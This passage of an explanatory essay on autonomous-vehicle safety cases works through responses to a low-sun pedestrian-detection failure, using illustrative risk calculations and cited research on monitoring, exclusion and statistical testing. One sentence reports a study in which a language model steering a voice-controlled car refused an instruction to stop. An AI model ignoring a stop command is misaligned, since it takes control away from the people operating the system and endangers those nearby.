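| Fix the car | The claim stays and gets new evidence | Some of the old evidence no longer applies |
| Narrow the claim | The claim no longer covers low sun | The claim above it may no longer follow |
| Accept the failure | The claim allows a stated rate of misses, and the argument shows that the resulting risk is acceptable | The team may choose the rate to fit the test result |

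Narrowing the claim is the easiest option to get wrong. The claim "the car detects pedestrians except in low sun" does not support the claim that the car avoids pedestrians throughout its ODD, even if it is true. The developer has to add a claim that something else protects pedestrians in low sun, or that the car does not drive then.

A developer should also leave unanswered objections visible. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) does this in a safety argument for a car that a driver steers by voice through a language model. The argument draws on ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448, and the paper identifies which claims lack sufficient support. One is the claim about a safety monitor, because nobody has established how the monitor would work. In the paper's tests, one model refused an instruction to stop. The argument does not justify putting such a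 system on the road, but a reviewer can see what is missing.

Counter-evidence can also emerge after release. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators to detect it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) adds that measuring whether a claim holds in use can reveal a situation that the original argument did not cover. When field data contradict the safety case, the process Wagner and Carlan recommend can include grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause.

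### Three responses to the low-sun failure

In the first version of the low-sun calculation, the safeguards failed in 1 of 100 misses and the car had 10⁻⁸ hazardous events per hour, against a criterion of 10⁻⁹. The table compares three responses, starting from that figure. (All figures for this example are illustrative.)

| Response | Calculation | Hazardous events per hour | Assumption most likely to fail |
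|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining cuts the detector's misses tenfold | 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ | The safeguards handle the remaining misses as well as they handled the old ones |
| A monitor catches 90% of dangerous cases in time | 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ | The monitor's misses are independent of the other safeguards' failures |
| The developer excludes the condition, but the car fails to detect it in 5% of the exposure | 10⁻⁸ × 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The undetected 5% is no more dangerous than the rest |

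#### Retraining

As explained earlier, the team needs about 30,000 fresh encounters without a miss, and evidence that retraining has not caused new failures elsewhere.

Even then, the risk may not have fallen tenfold, because retraining tends to remove the easiest misses first. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 misses by the old detector happened in severe glare, and that the safeguards failed in 10% of those 50 and 0.5% of the other 950, about ten failures in all. Retraining then removes 900 of the easier misses and none of the severe ones. The detector misses a tenth as many people, but the safeguards still fail about five times, so the risk has fallen only by about half, to roughly 5 × 10⁻⁹. To detect this, the team has to record how severe the glare was in each remaining miss and test the safeguards in the same conditions.

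The old driving evidence may also lose much of its value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies the simpler case of an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer conditions. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about as much as 120 failure-free summer scenarios, and further winter scenarios add less and less.

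They leave changes to the system, such as software updates, to future work. A developer applying the same idea to a retrained detector would need good reasons to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. Retraining can cause regressions, so high confidence in this is hard to justify.

#### Monitoring

The developer has to support the claims that the system monitors erroneous behaviour sufficiently and that its response to that behaviour is acceptable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) treats these as separate claims. If the monitor catches 29 cases in a row and the car responds in time in each, the team can be 95% confident that both will happen in at least 90% of such cases, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

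All 29 must be cases in which the detector and the other safeguards have failed. By the original calculation, one such case arises in 100 million hours of driving, so the team has to create them on a test track or in a simulator. A 90% success rate over all missed pedestrians is not enough. The monitor could reach that rate by catching 90.5% of the misses that the other safeguards also handle and only 40% of those that they do not, which would leave a risk of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

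This could easily happen if glare affects the monitor too. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a safety check cannot catch a missed pedestrian if it relies on the same internal picture of the surroundings as the driving software, because the pedestrian is missing from that picture. They also conclude that no feasible method can validate that failures are independent, although a team can gain modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is absent.

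Records of the monitor's errors have to be detailed enough to support the claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record that a monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. It finds that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data even when they try to use them cautiously.

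In one example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, missing two dangers and raising two false alarms. An assessor who knows only that there were four errors cannot tell whether the monitor missed four dangers or none. Classifying the errors also takes work. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, it may have prevented a collision or braked unnecessarily, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

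#### Exclusion

If the car detects the excluded condition 95% of the time, it still spends 0.025% of its driving time in low sun on wet roads, or 0.9 seconds per hour. The team can measure this by checking a random sample of recorded drives for glare that the route planner failed to predict. The check needs a source of information independent of the planner, such as people watching the video, because the planner's output does not include the glare it missed.

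The remaining 0.9 seconds may be unusually dangerous. The planner is likely to miss glare that begins suddenly, such as when a cloud moves or the car turns a corner, and the car would then have had no chance to slow down. If those seconds are more than twice as dangerous as the average, the risk exceeds the criterion.

The exclusion has its own risks. In UL's example of snow, the developer must argue that the car can end its trip safely if unforecast snow begins, perhaps by stopping in its lane. The developer also needs evidence that snow is so rare in the area that the extra risk from such stops is acceptable. Koopman (2025) likewise considers a safety case incomplete until it covers who or what handles a departure from the specified environment.

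For low sun, the exclusion leaves 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ events per hour for these extra risks. If one exit in ten million leads to a hazardous event, the car can make at most one exit every 200 hours. More frequent exits would cancel this response's advantage over the other two.

### Combining responses

Retraining or monitoring alone brings the risk exactly to the limit if every assumption holds. That leaves no room for error or for the other missed pedestrians that the criterion has to cover. The developer therefore has a good reason to combine responses, but it matters which ones are combined.

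Suppose retraining only halves the risk, as in the severe-glare example, and the car fails to detect the excluded condition in 15% of the exposure instead of 5%. Retraining and excluding the condition together still meet the criterion, leaving a risk of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the developer combines retraining with the weaker monitor instead, which catches only 40% of the cases that matter, about 3 × 10⁻⁹ remains.

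Retraining and exclusion make the better pair here because they depend on different inputs. The detector needs a usable image, while the route planner needs the sun's position, a map and information about recent rain. A camera-based monitor would probably perform poorly in the same glare as the detector. Retraining and exclusion can still fail together if the glare that the planner misses is also the worst for the detector, so the team should test the retrained detector in sudden glare.

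The developer can also use the two responses in sequence, excluding low sun within days, retraining the detector over the following months, and lifting the exclusion once the new evidence is good enough. The safety case needs a version for each stage, because a claim about the retrained detector does not apply to cars that still run the old one.

### Accepting the risk

A developer can't justify accepting a calculated risk of 10⁻⁸ when its own criterion is 10⁻⁹. It can justify acceptance if better data show that the original estimate was too high. For example, field records might show 0.02 pedestrian conflicts per hour in low sun on wet roads instead of 0.2, which would reduce the calculated risk to 10⁻⁹ without any change to the car. The developer would have to collect the data in a representative way, keep the criterion it set before the tests, and check that no situation always makes the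 car fail.

A small fleet is a weaker reason to accept the risk. A thousand cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have about 0.004 hazardous events a year at the original rate, so the developer would very probably see none. But each hour of driving would still carry ten times the accepted risk. The fleet's size could therefore justify a small trial only if the limit applied to the total number of events rather than to the rate per hour.

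A planned update does not justify the decision either. Wagner and Carlan warn developers not to justify low initial safety goals by saying that later updates will fix the problems. If the current risk is too high, the developer has to restrict the car until the update arrives.

Sometimes the developer has no evidence that the risk is too high but cannot prove that it is low enough. For this situation, *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about unknown scenarios, but it does not apply to the low-sun failure, where the developer has already estimated the risk at ten times the acceptable level.

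### Whether testing can support such low rates

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot justify the confidence that critical systems need. They put the US fatal accident rate at a little over 10 per billion miles, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 mph. They think the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, which would mean a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

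If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it, they put the chance of another *n* hours without a failure at about 50%. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates *λ* as equally likely before the test:

*P = ∫ e^(−2nλ) dλ / ∫ e^(−nλ) dλ = (1/2n) / (1/n) = 1/2*

Even this weak assurance for a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies of the system in parallel would still take more than a century. The environment and the software would also have to stay the same throughout the test.

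Aircraft makers meet such targets because they do have other information. They understand how the system works and can examine its design for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that this work makes engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults. After *n* hours without a failure, conservative Bayesian inference then supports a prediction of another 10*n* hours without a failure. This method uses the least favourable assumptions compatible with what the engineers know.

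The arithmetic shows where the confidence comes from. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system survives the first *n* hours. The chance of surviving the next 10*n* is then

*(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)*

This is at least 96% whatever the value of *x*. But it was at least 95% before the test, because a system without faults never fails. If the engineers had been only 50% confident that the system had no faults, the same test would guarantee only about 60%. Most of the assurance therefore comes from understanding the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks. They recommend surrounding the network with simpler safeguards that engineers can analyse, such as conventional emergency braking, but concede that these may react late or too abruptly.

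Researchers who rely on statistical evidence reply that nobody has to use test results on their own. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes rigorously combining them with evidence from design and verification. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), gives an example in which prior evidence reduces the fatality-free driving required from 275 million miles, a figure from the research organisation RAND, to 69 million. But if 43 fatalities occur, the method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the approaches it was compared with.

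Developers can also prove safety in stages, a method called bootstrapping. They first show that a small fleet is safe enough for its first year, then use that year's experience to justify a longer period with more cars. Koopman criticises this when it rests only on tests and accumulated driving, but accepts it when developers have good prior reasons for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the first users face a higher estimated risk, but argue that the risk is tolerable at every stage.

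Both sides use conservative Bayesian inference and neither relies on testing alone, but they disagree about how much confidence anyone can have in a neural network before it drives. Bloomfield and Rushby are more convincing about a detector on its own, because good scores on test images do not provide the kind of understanding that makes aircraft software trustworthy. The statistical approach is more promising for a whole car with several independent ways of detecting a pedestrian.

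The low-sun calculation avoids a billion-hour test by multiplying several larger probabilities, each of which a team can measure. The difficult part is measuring how often the safeguards fail when the detector misses a pedestrian. To show with 95% confidence that they fail in at most 1 of 100 misses, the team needs about 300 misses with no safeguard failure. If the retrained detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, collecting that many would take about three million encounters. The team would have to provoke the misses instead, for example by shining a bright lamp into the camera on a wet track, and then show that the safeguards respond as they would in real low sun.
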